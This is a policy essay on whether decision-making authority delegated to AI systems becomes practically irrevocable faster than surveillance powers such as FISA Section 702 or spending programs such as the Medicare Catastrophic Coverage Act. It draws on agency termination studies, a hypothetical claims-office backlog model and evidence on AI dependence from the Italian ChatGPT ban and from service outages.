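# Would authority granted to AI become irrevocable sooner than surveillance and spending programs?

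## What it means to grant authority to an AI system and to take it back

An AI mandate is a grant of authority under which an AI system carries out a public or institutional function, such as deciding benefit claims or granting visas. It usually runs for a set term. Legislatures have long set time limits on powers they were unsure about, expecting to vote later on whether to continue them. The US Congress, for example, passed Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act in 2008 with an expiry date and has renewed it more than once. By the time of the vote, though, a program may have staff, suppliers and people who count on it, and no legislator may be willing to accept the consequences of stopping it. Political scientists call part of this process policy feedback, in which a program creates beneficiaries and officials who then defend it. Surveillance powers and spending programs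 are the usual examples of statutory programs, which a law creates and then funds or authorizes. The question is whether authority granted to AI systems would become this hard to revoke sooner than those programs do.

The business press also uses "mandate" for an employer's order that staff use AI tools, but such an order leaves the decisions with the staff. Likewise, an official who has a chatbot summarize a file and then decides the case has only used AI, whereas an agency whose system issues the decision has given away some of its authority. Australia's Office of Parliamentary Counsel, which drafts the government's bills, draws the legal line in about the same place. According to its *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making* (2026), a system that itself makes an administrative decision under legislation needs "express legislative authority".

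The line between recommending and deciding is less clear in practice than in law. An officer who approves several hundred machine recommendations a day is legally the decision-maker, but the office may depend on the machine as heavily as if the machine made the decisions itself. Evidence about ordinary use of AI is therefore relevant to how quickly a formal grant of authority would become hard to end.

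### Laws that already let a computer decide

Legislatures first granted such authority decades ago. Section 2 of the UK's *Social Security Act 1998* lets an officer, or "a computer for whose operation such an officer is responsible", make decisions that fall to the Secretary of State under a list of benefit laws. Where a contractor may make a decision, a computer that the contractor runs may too. The list originally had eight entries. Parliament has since added seven, the last in 2017, and the list now includes state pension credit and the 2012 law behind universal credit. As of 1 August 2026, the section has no expiry date.

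Australia's version gives a minister more room. Parliament inserted section 495A into the Migration Act in 2001, according to *Computer says no* in the lawyers' magazine LSJ. The text in force on 4 June 2026 lets the Minister "arrange for the use, under the Minister's control, of computer programs" to make decisions, exercise powers or meet obligations under the "designated migration law" (Federal Register of Legislation, 2026). The law treats whatever the program does as the Minister's own act. The designated law includes several subdivisions of the Act on visas, plus any other provision the Minister adds by legislative instrument, so it can grow without a new Act. In 2024 the government used that route for provisions on a single visa condition, as Migration Alliance's *Migration (Designated Migration Law* (2024) reported. This section has no expiry date either. The Federal Register of Legislation's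 *Migration Act 1958* (1958) entry lists the Act as in force, with a further compilation dated 8 October 2026. Section 101B of the *National Health Act 1953*, on the legal database AustLII, has a similar clause for parts of Australia's health system.

Neither the British section nor section 495A mentions AI. Both use just the word "computer", so they would seem to cover a trained model as well as a program that follows fixed rules, though that is an inference from the wording and a court might not accept it. *Good decision making*, in the British barristers' magazine Counsel, warns that a system without enough human oversight could amount to an unlawful delegation of authority or an unlawful fettering of discretion, which occurs when an official applies a rule mechanically where the law requires judgment. An Australian parliamentary committee had the same worry about plans to automate migration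 decisions. It asked the minister for assurances that no tool would completely automate discretionary decisions, according to iTnews' *Gov asked to explain automated decision plans in migration, biosecurity*.

Departments have also tended to use less than the statutes allow. In 2021 the UK's benefits department maintained that it made no automated decisions and automated only rules-based processing steps, according to *Reforming Benefits Decision-Making* (2021), a report by the law reform charity JUSTICE. Australia's Home Affairs department goes further. It told The Koala News, an education news site, that it has used computer-assisted processing for more than 20 years, including in decisions to grant visas, and that a human officer makes every refusal (*Home Affairs confirms computer assisted processing used in student visa system*). An enabling statute only gives permission, so an AI mandate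 begins when an agency acts on that permission. The Australian division of labor probably also helps preserve some human skill, because officers still handle the cases that fail.

Australia is now reconsidering the safeguards. In July 2026 the federal government said it would develop a framework for automated decisions in its agencies (Pollock, *Govt to develop framework regulating the use of ADM within federal agencies*, 2026). In September Kate Chaney, a member of parliament, introduced a bill that she presents as an answer to Robodebt, the automated debt-recovery scheme that a royal commission found unlawful in 2023 (Kate Chaney MP, *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026*, 2026). The bill would have agencies tell people when automation settled their case and would let humans override the computer, but the government is unlikely to support it, according to *Push for path to appeal computer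 determined health care* (Kate Chaney MP, 2026). These measures would improve the handling of individual decisions, which is a separate matter from whether an agency could do without the system.

### Taking a grant back

In law, both grants are easy to undo. Section 495A uses the word "may" and does not oblige the Minister to keep an arrangement running. Parliament could repeal either section in an ordinary bill. A grant becomes practically irrevocable when it can still be legally undone but no reviewer would undo it, because the consequences of stopping would be too severe.

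Human institutions can already have the legal power to take back authority without being able to do the work they delegated. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (Caputo, 2025) draws on American administrative law to ask when people should let AI systems make decisions about governing AI. It recommends delegating for specific and limited purposes, under a clear guiding principle, and with duties to give reasons and submit to review. Caputo also remarks that Congress would have to reconstruct itself entirely to perform the functions that agencies now perform. He offers this as a reason to rely on expertise, but it also implies that Congress could abolish an agency by statute and be unable to take over its work immediately. His safeguards govern how a delegate behaves while it holds power, and an agency could satisfy all of them and still be indispensable.

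Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, draw a related distinction on a far larger scale, between handing over authority and permanent human disempowerment. They argue that people who hand over authority may keep effective decision rights, options for replacing the system, and institutions able to revise the arrangement. Disempowerment becomes permanent when people lose any realistic way to take authority back. The same reasoning applies to a single office, where the loss would be smaller and could be measured.

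Taking authority back from an AI system can mean two things. Provider replacement moves a function from one AI system to another, while function withdrawal takes it away from AI altogether and either returns it to people or ends it. Both have a switching cost, meaning the money, time and output lost in changing arrangements. A ministry that swaps vendors needs a contract, a data transfer and a period of testing, but its staff need not know how to decide a claim. A ministry that returns the function to people needs staff who do. How often provider replacement works in practice depends on markets, and it helps only when the trouble lies with one vendor. A ministry that has lost confidence in AI decisions generally gains little from buying them elsewhere.

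Section 495B of the Australian Act provides a weaker remedy than either. If a certificate states that a program was not functioning correctly, the Minister may substitute a decision more favorable to the applicant, but has no duty even to consider doing so. A substitution corrects one person's case without withdrawing the program's authority to make decisions.

### When a renewal is a real choice

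Reviewers have a real choice about renewing an AI system's authority only while the loss from stopping, over the time needed to restore the work, is smaller than the harm they fear from continuing. This test is an inference from the gap between legal and practical power, and neither Caputo nor the Sienickis put it this way.

The loss from switching off an AI system depends mostly on fallback capacity, the share of its work that people or other systems could take over immediately. Social Security Scotland, the Scottish benefits agency, has kept some of this capacity. Its computer checks the criteria for certain winter payments and makes the award automatically, while caseworkers deal with manual applications, according to Social Security Scotland's *Automated decision making*. An agency run this way has people who know the rules, but it may not have enough of them to take on all the automated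 work at once.

The test counts only the loss during restoration, because a grant could otherwise fail just for the sensible reason that the system decides claims better than people did. That loss arises even if the rebuilt human office would be as good as the machine. To avoid it, reviewers may renew a grant they would have refused on the first day with the same fears they have now, and in that case they are renewing it out of dependence.

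The other side of the comparison is the harm reviewers fear, which may differ greatly from the actual harm. They will keep renewing a system whose failures go unnoticed. A scandal can suddenly raise their fear and reopen a decision that had seemed final, so practical irrevocability may not be permanent.

People who work with a system face a smaller version of the same decision every day. Their threshold of return is the value below which they would stop using AI and go back to working without it. This can be far lower than the value at which they would have adopted the system, and reviewers who consult only users will hear about the lower one.

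### An invented claims office

In this hypothetical example, an office uses an AI system to decide 10,000 claims each working day. When the system starts, the human staff could still decide all 10,000, but their capacity halves every 18 months as people leave or lose practice. If the office shuts the system down, staff capacity rises steadily, by 500 claims a day for each month of 21 working days. New claims keep arriving at the same rate throughout.

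G is the shortfall on the day of shutdown, measured as the number of daily claims that nobody can decide. The shortfall shrinks to zero over G/500 months and averages G/2 over that period, so the backlog at the end is 21 × G² / 1,000 claims.

| System stopped after | Human capacity that day | Time to full capacity | Backlog by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 6,300 claims a day | 7 months | 0.29 million |
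| 3 years | 2,500 claims a day | 15 months | 1.18 million |
| 5 years | 990 claims a day | 18 months | 1.70 million |

The backlog remains after the office returns to full capacity, because 10,000 new claims still come in each day. After a shutdown at five years, a person who applies just as the office recovers joins a queue about 170 working days long. To shorten the queue, the office must hire more staff than it had before.

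The backlog created by taking authority back from an AI system rises quickly with years of use and then levels off. It grows with the square of the shortfall in human capacity, so three years of use produce about four times the backlog of one year. With no human capacity left, the backlog would be 2.1 million. It reaches most of that by year five and is only a little larger at year ten.

To apply the renewal test, suppose the reviewers fear the system enough to accept a backlog of up to one million claims rather than renew it. Measuring fear in claims is a large simplification. The office passes the one-million limit after about two and a half years. If human capacity halved every three years instead of every 18 months, it would pass the limit after about five years. If capacity still halved every 18 months but the office could rebuild it twice as fast, adding 1,000 claims a day each month,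 it would pass the limit after about eight years. In this office at least, retraining people faster delays that point more than slowing the loss of skill does.

### Two senses of "faster"

An AI mandate could become irrevocable faster than a surveillance program in the sense that it takes fewer years. For statutory programs, the closest available measure is the termination hazard, the probability that a program still running at a given age ends in the following year. It is an imperfect measure of irrevocability because legislatures may keep a program on its merits even when they could feasibly end it.

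"Faster" can also mean that a grant becomes irrevocable before its first review, which depends on the review interval as well as the technology. The hypothetical claims office becomes irrevocable after two and a half years. If it is reviewed every two years, stopping it at the first vote would create a backlog of about 0.76 million, and the reviewers would still have a choice. If its term is five years, they lose that choice halfway through. A hypothetical surveillance program that takes eight years to become irrevocable and has a ten-year term entrenches itself much more slowly, but its first review still comes too late.

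The two senses can therefore lead to opposite answers about the same pair of programs, and a legislature controls only the interval. Section 2 and section 495A, which already permit computer decisions under British and Australian law, set no interval, so an agency could pass its own two-and-a-half-year mark with no vote scheduled.

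## How fast surveillance and spending programs become hard to end

Political scientists use the termination hazard to measure how long programs and agencies last. If 100 programs reach their fifth birthday and four of them end before their sixth, the hazard at age five is 4%. Small differences in the hazard compound, because a program's chance of reaching a given age is the product of its yearly chances of survival. At a steady hazard of 1% a year, 90% of programs are still running after ten years, and it takes 69 years for half of them to end. At 5% a year, 60% last ten years and half end within 14 years.

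If programs become entrenched over time, their risk of being ended should fall as they age, and how quickly it falls would be the closest thing to a measure of how fast this happens.

### How often programs and agencies end

For a long time, the usual view was that government bodies almost never die. Herbert Kaufman's *Are Government Agencies Immortal?* (1976) found that 148 of the 175 US federal agencies he studied from 1923 still existed in 1973, which means about a third of 1% ended each year. But comparing only those two dates misses the short-lived agencies that were created and abolished in between.

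David Lewis, in *The Politics of Agency Termination* (2002), avoided this problem by following agencies from their creation. Of those created between 1946 and 1997, 62% had ended by 1997. Agencies ended more often after political turnover, and some that were insulated from political control lasted longer.

Berry, Burden and Howell, in *After Enactment* (2010), counted programs instead of agencies, tracing 2,059 federal domestic programs created from 1971 to 2003. They separated outright endings from restructuring, in which a program survives in altered form, and found that both were common. An interview about the work puts outright endings at about 1% a year in a program's first decade, which would leave roughly nine in ten still running after ten years. The party makeup of Congress had a strong effect, and a program was most likely to be killed, restructured or cut when the sitting Congress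 differed sharply from the one that had created it. A young program can therefore be at greater risk than an old one if its sponsors have just lost their majority.

Much of the gap between Lewis's 62% and a rate of 1% a year probably comes from what each study counted. An agency can close while its work continues elsewhere. *Political Learning from Rare Events* (Carpenter and Lewis, 2004) gives the example of the Federal Home Loan Bank Board, which Congress abolished in 1989 after the savings and loan crisis. Its regulatory duties went to two new bodies and a restructured third. In the terms used for AI mandates, this was closer to provider replacement than to function withdrawal. The much lower program figure is the better baseline for whether a government can stop doing something.

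These studies cover agencies and domestic programs. There are too few surveillance powers to estimate a hazard rate, so evidence on how fast they become hard to end has to come from individual cases.

### A risk that rises before it falls

Anthony Downs claimed in 1967 that the older a bureau is, the less likely it is to die. The reasoning goes back to Herbert Simon and his colleagues, who argued in 1950 that an agency survives by building ties with the groups it serves and with legislators, and that these ties strengthen with time. On this account, an agency is most at risk of being abolished just after its creation.

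Theories of agency design imply instead that an agency should be safest when it is new and more vulnerable as its sponsors leave office. The coalition that creates an agency tries to protect it and is unlikely to break up within a two-year election cycle.

Carpenter and Lewis proposed a third pattern, in which an agency's risk of being closed is low in its first years, rises as evidence about it comes in, and later falls. In their model, a politician creates an agency without knowing whether it will be competent or faithful to its purpose. She learns mainly from failures and scandals, because agencies rarely make the news and the news is usually bad. Closing the agency is expensive and practically impossible to undo, so she waits while there is still something worth learning and acts only once the evidence against the agency outweighs the cost of closing it. Carpenter and Lewis found this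 pattern among federal agencies created between 1946 and 1997, with the risk peaking five years after creation.

Closure rates can rise and then fall simply because politicians learn which agencies are flawed. Suppose three in ten new agencies are flawed and have a serious failure once every two years on average, while sound agencies fail too rarely to affect the result. Politicians forgive an agency's first failure and close it at the second. Then 2.7% of agencies close in the first year, 5.8% of those still open close in the third, and 0.9% of those still open close in the tenth.

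The hazard in this example falls only because most of the flawed agencies have already closed. No agency gains defenders, and closing one is as hard in year ten as in year one. A falling hazard in real data is therefore weak evidence of practical irrevocability, since weeding out flawed agencies produces the same curve as entrenchment. A hazard that rises and then falls is not conclusive evidence for the learning model either. As Carpenter and Lewis acknowledge in a footnote, the same pattern would appear if an agency's first coalition dissolved and the agency later built a new one.

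Carpenter and Lewis also found that fewer agencies were closed when deficits were high, and also when government was divided, even though almost everyone who proposes closing an agency promises savings. Closing an agency costs money in the short run, including severance pay, relocation and concessions to those who object. If the government's legal duties remain, it must also pay someone else to perform them. Hazel O'Leary made this point to Congress in 1996 when, as Secretary of Energy, she opposed abolishing her department. She cited a Congressional Budget Office study of Reagan-era proposals, which found savings of only $3.5 million, from eliminating the Secretary's office and its staff. She had an interest in keeping the department, but the deficit finding fits her argument. Reviewers may keep a program they would like to end because they can't afford the short-term cost of ending it.

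The five-year peak suggests that reviewers of an AI mandate could learn enough to act only after they had lost the ability to do so. The hypothetical claims office described earlier lost its real choice about renewal after two and a half years. If its reviewers learned as slowly as the politicians in these data, they would be most ready to act about two and a half years too late. A shorter term would bring the vote forward, but the reviewers would know less when they voted. This inference may be too pessimistic, because an AI system that decides thousands of claims a day leaves far more evidence than an agency that makes the news once in several years, provided that somebody checks the decisions.

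### How a program acquires defenders

Policy feedback explains why a program might become harder to end over time, even if nobody would create it again. Paul Pierson set out the idea in *When Effect Becomes Cause* (1993) and applied it to pensions, housing and income support in *Dismantling the Welfare State?* (1994).

A program starts to become hard to end when it delivers something to identifiable people, such as a monthly check. Recipients then know exactly what they would lose, while the taxpayers who fund the program each pay a little and seldom notice. Organizations form or grow around the benefit, and the officials who run it gain budgets and expertise that legislators come to rely on. People also make commitments that make sense only if the program continues. A worker who expects a state pension saves less, and a family takes on a mortgage because the interest is deductible. By the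 time a legislator proposes a cut, the program has more defenders than it had supporters when it passed, and the cut would cause losses that people would not have faced if the law had never passed.

Pierson's comparison of British and American pensions shows how much a program's age affects how hard it is to cut. Britain's State Earnings-Related Pension Scheme began collecting contributions in 1978 and was not due to pay full pensions until 1998. Margaret Thatcher's government first proposed abolishing it and then, in 1986, cut it heavily and encouraged workers to leave for private pensions. US Social Security had been paying monthly benefits since 1940, and Ronald Reagan's attempt at large cuts in 1981 failed quickly.

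Part of the difference is financial. In a mature system of this kind, today's contributions pay today's pensioners, so a government that wants to move to private savings must ask one generation of workers to pay for both current pensioners and their own retirement. The British scheme was eight years old in 1986 and still owed relatively little.

The comparison suggests that policy feedback depends on when benefits are paid rather than on how old the law is. A program that pays out from its first month can build a constituency within a year or two, while one that promises payment in twenty years may still be easy to cut after eight. But the comparison covers only two countries, and Thatcher also had a kind of parliamentary majority that no American president can count on.

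### The Medicare benefit that lasted seventeen months

The Medicare Catastrophic Coverage Act is the best-known case of a large American benefit that did not become entrenched. Medicare, the federal health insurance program for older people, could leave patients with very large bills after a long illness. The Act limited what they paid for hospital stays and doctors and added prescription drug coverage. It passed both chambers of Congress by wide margins, with the support of AARP, the largest organization of older Americans, and President Reagan signed it on 1 July 1988.

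Congress required the beneficiaries to pay for all of it. Everyone enrolled paid a small additional monthly premium, and those with higher incomes also owed a surtax of up to $800 a person for 1989. Roughly four in ten enrollees would have owed the surtax. Many of them faced a new tax for protection similar to what they already had from a former employer or a private policy.

The benefits arrived more slowly than the costs. The hospital benefit started in January 1989, but the limit on doctors' bills was not due until 1990 and the main drug benefit not until 1991. Older people protested through the summer of 1989, and in a widely televised scene in Chicago they surrounded the car of Dan Rostenkowski, who chaired the House committee responsible for Medicare's finances. In October the House voted 360 to 66 for repeal. George H. W. Bush signed the repeal in December, about seventeen months after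 the program became law.

Nearly every step of the feedback process worked in reverse here. The people who paid were easy to identify and knew what they owed, while those who would gain most were future patients who didn't yet know they would need the help. The drug benefit had not begun, so hardly anyone had planned their life around it. Congress kept some provisions that helped poor people through Medicaid, a separate program. Those recipients were not paying the surtax, so the people protesting it had nothing to gain from ending that help.

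The Act shows that a spending program can go seventeen months without becoming hard to end when its costs are visible and its benefits come late. It does not show that spending programs generally take longer than that. If Congress had started the drug benefit in the first month and paid for it out of general taxes, the 1989 vote might well have gone the other way.

An AI mandate could resemble either case. A system that speeds up decisions benefits applicants from the first day, but few of them may know why their decisions came faster, and it is doubtful that they would organize to defend the system. Its more reliable defenders would probably be the officials who would otherwise have to do the work.

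### Section 702 after its repeal

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) lets US intelligence agencies require communications companies to hand over the messages of foreigners abroad without a court order for each target. It has few beneficiaries in Pierson's sense. Its defenders are mostly officials and the legislators who oversee them, and they argue that ending it would be dangerous.

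Every renewal of Section 702 since 2008 has set a new expiry date, and changes to the law have usually come with renewals, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act*. The last full renewal, in April 2024, ran for two years. After two short extensions in the spring of 2026, the law lapsed on 12 June for the first time in its almost eighteen years, as the privacy group EPIC expected in *FISA Section 702 Almost Certain to Expire After House Votes Against Extension* (2026).

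Official estimates of Section 702's value were very high. McDaniel's *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* (2026) reported the government's figure that more than 60% of the President's Daily Brief, the daily intelligence summary for the president, relied on information collected under Section 702. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence estimated that there were 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) on the news site anoni.net. Four days before the deadline, the Senate Republican Leader's *Senate Democrats Must Not Let FISA Section 702 Lapse* (2026) quoted a warning from the Joint Chiefs of Staff that losing the power or having it reduced would "significantly impair U.S. security". One speaker in The Washington Times (2026) called even a couple of days of "going dark" a huge risk.

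These figures come from agencies that wanted the law renewed. The 60% figure measures how much of the brief drew on Section 702. Without Section 702, the president might lose less than that, because agencies might have found some of the same facts by other means. Nobody has published an estimate of how many.

Collection did not stop in June because the 2008 law's transition rules let any order, authorization or directive already issued continue until its own expiry date, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026). The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which approves the program's procedures for up to a year at a time, had reportedly done so in March 2026. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute that favors tighter limits on the program, calculates that collection can continue until 17 March 2027. In a briefing before the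 June deadline, it had argued that the talk of "going dark" was a myth.

The remaining worry was that companies would refuse to cooperate. The Washington Times reported that Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, recalled providers telling Congress in 2024 that the court's approval would not be enough for them. It also reported that Representative Jim Himes, his counterpart in the House, noted that no court had tested the theory that such approval was enough. In a close precedent from 2008, however, the surveillance court held that it could still enforce directives issued under an earlier surveillance law after that law had expired, according to the Congressional Research Service. The transition rules also preserve the companies' protection from lawsuits.

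Five months of experience have mostly supported the calmer forecast. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, testified in November that the lapse had not substantially reduced the number of foreign communications collected. He still wanted a prompt renewal because he feared that companies would stop complying. Since he was arguing for renewal, he had no obvious reason to understate the damage. *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*, a Banner and Backbone newsletter, reported this testimony, crediting The Intercept.

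Pressure on Congress faded too, and a month after the lapse lawmakers appeared to be in no rush to act, according to Roll Call's *Where has all the FISA fire gone?* (2026). Baratta (2026) reported in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* that supporters have since tried to attach a renewal to the annual defense bill. Opponents want a warrant requirement for searches of Americans' messages. The law was still lapsed on 4 December, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute*, and the defense bill was still under negotiation on 2 December.

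Congress let the law behind an eighteen-year-old surveillance power expire, which refutes the strongest claim, that no legislature would dare. But the lapse doesn't prove that the power could always have been revoked. The members who voted against an extension knew, or could have known, that collection would continue for nine months under the existing approval, so they could give up the statute without accepting the loss that the agencies warned about. Congress will face a harder test on 17 March 2027 if it has not acted and the approval runs out.

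Congress has also shown that it can shrink part of the program without ending it. The most disputed use of Section 702 is the Federal Bureau of Investigation's searches of the collected data for Americans' information. By the bureau's own statistics, these searches fell 94%, from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025, while collection continued. In 2024 Congress wrote the bureau's internal approval procedures for these searches into law. Most of the drop had happened by then or soon after, since the 2024 total was 5,518, so the new law can't account for all of it.

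### What stopping would cost, and what a vote could restore

When the court's approval expires, the agencies will generally have to apply for an individual order for each target. According to the Congressional Research Service, an application must include a sworn statement of why the officer believes that the target is a foreign power or its agent. The court must find probable cause for that belief. To cover all 349,823 targets of 2025, the agencies would have to file about 1,400 applications every working day for a year. Many of those targets would presumably not meet the standard. The agencies can collect communications exclusively between foreign powers without a court order, but that would not cover most individuals.

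Fallback capacity for Section 702 is therefore low when measured by targets, but it may be much higher in terms of useful intelligence, because the agencies would apply first for the targets that mattered most. In June two Senate committee chairs, Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley, wrote to Secretary of State Marco Rubio asking that the agencies identify which targets they might lose and how else they could reach them. They also asked for a draft executive order to fill the gap, if necessary. This suggests that, six days before the lapse, senior overseers did not have a satisfactory plan for doing without the program.

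Restoring Section 702 would be legally simple. Congress could reinstate it with or without amendments, either permanently or until a new expiry date. The government would then need the court to approve new procedures before it could issue new directives. While collection continues under the old approval, the analysts, technical connections and companies' compliance staff remain in place, so little would need restarting. After a long interruption, the agencies could resume collection, but they could not recover phone calls that nobody had recorded, and they might have to rebuild teams that had moved to other work. How long that would take is unknown, since the program has never been switched off.

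A cash benefit is easier to restart. If a legislature ends one and regrets it, it can vote the money again, pay arrears and use much the same records. Recipients bear the loss in the meantime, and some of it is permanent, because back pay does not undo an eviction. But the ability to run the program survives, at least for a while. Reversing the Medicare repeal in 1990 would have taken votes and money, since hospitals were still treating the same patients.

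Agencies are the hardest to bring back. Carpenter and Lewis treat closing an agency as irreversible because recreating the same one afterward is virtually impossible. In 1995, Congress eliminated its Office of Technology Assessment, which advised members on science and technology. A later Congress could have created an office with the same name and budget, but it would have had to hire a staff and earn members' trust from scratch.

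Ending one of these programs usually means the government does less, which leaves a gap in payments, intelligence or advice. Withdrawing an AI mandate from a claims office would be different, because the claims would still arrive and the law would still require someone to decide them. A vote can restore authority and money to the human staff on the same day, but it can't restore their capacity to do the work. That is one reason to expect an AI mandate to become practically irrevocable sooner than a cash benefit, even if it never gains the defenders a cash benefit has. Section 702 is a closer comparison, since foreign threats also continue after a repeal and the older method of individual orders can handle only part of the volume. But the agencies have had to keep using that method for targets Section 702 never covered, including people inside the United States.

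## How fast AI use turns into dependence

Section 702 surveillance needed a statute, court approval and directives to companies before it could collect anything, and Medicare's drug benefit was not due to start until more than two years after its law passed. An employee can use an AI system to draft a letter with just a browser and an account, which may be free, without anyone first creating an agency or approving a budget.

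AI also arrives inside software that an office already owns, when a supplier adds an assistant to a word processor or case-management system in an update. The US Office of Management and Budget (OMB) collects reports on AI from federal agencies. According to its *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), it would be impracticable for agencies to report every use of AI in off-the-shelf commercial products, so they only certify each year that such uses exist. They must still report individually any use that the government classes as high-impact.

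An AI mandate can't start this way, because a system that issues legal decisions generally needs a statute behind it. But the staff who work alongside that system may already have relied on AI for years, so the office may have lost some of its ability to work without AI before the first review interval begins.

### What the adoption figures count

The US Census Bureau regularly surveys firms on whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. Between 17% and 20% said yes from December 2025 to May 2026, according to the bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), and by July the share was about 22%. These figures are not directly comparable with earlier ones, because until November 2025 the question covered only AI used in "producing goods or services", and it now covers any business function. Allen (2026) calculates in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*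 that adoption, as measured by the old question, grew 68% in the year to September 2025.

This survey counts a firm that tried one AI tool once in the fortnight the same as a firm that could not operate without AI. Small firms also dominate the count. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a Census working paper based on the same survey, corrects for size. It found that 18% of firms used AI in the winter of 2025–26, but that those firms employed 32% of the workforce. Of these adopters, 57% confined AI to three or fewer business functions.

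Firms have also predicted their own adoption fairly well. In that winter survey, 22% expected to be using AI within six months, and roughly that share were. The Federal Reserve (2026) found the same for the first half of 2025, when adoption by the end of June matched what firms had planned in January. Adoption by firms looks more like a steady, planned rise than a rush.

More large companies, however, are scaling up AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks of several steps with little supervision. *The state of AI in 2026*, a survey by Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026) at the consulting firm McKinsey, reports that 40% of respondents from organizations with over $1 billion in annual revenue were scaling up agents, compared with 27% a year earlier. The share at smaller organizations stayed at 22%. Respondents judged for themselves what counted as scaling, and the share is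 much lower in any one part of a business. Across all 1,719 responses, 12% were scaling agents in IT and 3% in manufacturing, according to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*.

Only 37% of respondents to the McKinsey survey reported any effect of AI on operating profit, about the same share as the year before. This is only weak evidence that many firms could stop using AI without much visible loss, because if all of a firm's competitors use agents too, prices may fall until agents no longer raise anyone's profits. A firm that stopped using them would still be worse off.

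The best count of government AI use is the annual inventory of federal AI uses. The 2025 edition lists 3,611 uses at 56 agencies, up 105% from 1,757 the year before, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). ExecutiveGov's *Federal AI Use Cases Surge Past 3,600 as Agencies Scale Adoption* gives a 2024 figure of about 2,133, which would make the growth 69%. NASA went from fewer than 20 uses to 425, which accounts for at least a fifth of the increase. Better reporting probably explains some of the rest, as Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution told FedScoop. FedScoop also found that most of the listed uses were still in pilots or earlier stages. The inventory counts each tool as one use, whether it serves five people or a million applicants.

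### What Italian developers did without ChatGPT

None of these figures measures dependence. Two offices may both use AI every day, but when it fails, one loses some convenience while the other has to stop work. To tell them apart, someone has to measure how far output falls when the system goes off, compared with similar people who still have access, how long it stays down, and how people make up the loss. If they recover by switching to another AI system, that shows they can replace the provider, but it is little evidence of whether they could work without AI.

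The first large test came in Italy. On 1 April 2023, four months after ChatGPT's launch, the country's data protection authority blocked the chatbot over privacy concerns. Access returned in late April. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky used the block to study programmers on GitHub, a site where developers store and share code and which timestamps every public action. They compared the change in Italian developers' activity with the change among developers in neighboring countries over the same days, which should cancel out anything that affected both groups, such as the approach of Easter.

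*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, an early draft by Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), covered about 8,000 users. In the first two business days of Italy's ChatGPT ban, Italian developers who listed an employer or other organization were about half as likely as before to publish a release (a packaged version of a program that others can download). The effect was gone by the next three business days. But only 2.4% of these users published a release on a typical day, so the drop was about 1.2 percentage points, and broader measures of their output showed no clear change.

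People also got around the block quickly. On the first working day, Italian searches for virtual private networks, which can make a user appear to be in another country, jumped by 52 percentage points on Google's index of search interest. Use of hidden entry points to Tor, an anonymizing network, rose by about 9% over the week. Kreitmeir and Raschky suspected that developers' output fell because they were busy restoring their access.

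Their later paper, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), replaced the draft and weakened its main finding. They followed more than 36,000 users for four working days before and after the block and found no significant overall effect on the quantity or quality of output. Less experienced developers became about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two days, possibly because ChatGPT's mistakes had been slowing them down. The clearest loss was in closing issues, the routine work of resolving reported bugs and requests, which became about a third less likely on a given day.

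*Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) found a different result over a longer period. The study tracked 88,022 developers in Italy, France and Portugal from eight weeks before the four-week block until four weeks after it. Without ChatGPT, Italian developers' productivity, measured by new projects, code changes and proposed changes, fell by 6.4%, and their uptake of new programming languages fell by 8.4%. Bonabi and colleagues argue that four days is too short to see such effects, because software passes through cycles of design, coding and testing.

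Kreitmeir and Raschky found that less experienced people did better without ChatGPT, while Bonabi and colleagues found that novices gained the most productivity from it. Both results could hold if beginners at first benefited from avoiding its mistakes and later missed its help, but neither study tests that. Either way, the loss from going without ChatGPT was modest.

The test was also mild. GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant built on OpenAI's models, stayed available in Italy, as did the rival chatbots Claude and Bard. Italian developers lost access to one provider of a four-month-old product, and many probably regained it within days.

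### Outages and a suspended model

AI coding tools have changed a lot since 2023. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers through three generations of these tools. Coding activity rose by 40% with autocomplete, by a cumulative 140% with interactive agents and by 180% with agents that work on their own. Published releases rose by only about 30%.

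A rough calculation from these estimates suggests that if AI were switched off now and developers went back to their old pace, coding activity would fall by about 64%, but releases by only about 23%. A manager who tracks activity would therefore see far more dependence than a customer waiting for the finished program. Both drops could be larger, because some developers may have lost the skill to work at their old pace.

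Short failures of AI services are frequent and provide a more direct test. In *AIDA*, Wu (2026) built a registry of outages at 30 AI and computing providers since January 2025. During about one hour in seven, at least one provider of AI models was having a disruption that lasted between an hour and a day. Wu matched these disruptions to automated trading on Ethereum, a public blockchain that records the publication of each new trading program and every trade a running program makes.

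On the day of an eight-hour disruption at Anthropic or OpenAI, about a third fewer traders than usual published a new trading program. The number was also about a third below usual two days later, perhaps because work interrupted at an early stage would have been ready by then. Three days after the disruption, it was back to normal or above. Over the four days, traders published about 15% less, though the plausible range runs from almost no drop to 31%. The same traders kept publishing other kinds of programs at close to the usual rate, so a general slowdown is an unlikely explanation. Wu can't see which traders use AI tools, so the link to coding assistants is an inference.

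The programs already running kept trading normally. They react in fractions of a second, too fast to consult a remote AI model, so although AI had helped write them, it had no part in their decisions. If a public agency used AI to write the rules-based software that decides its claims, decisions would likewise continue through an outage, and only changes to the software would wait. If an AI model judged each claim, the decisions would stop too. AI mandates to judge individual cases are the most exposed to a switch-off, and Wu's reassuring result does not cover them.

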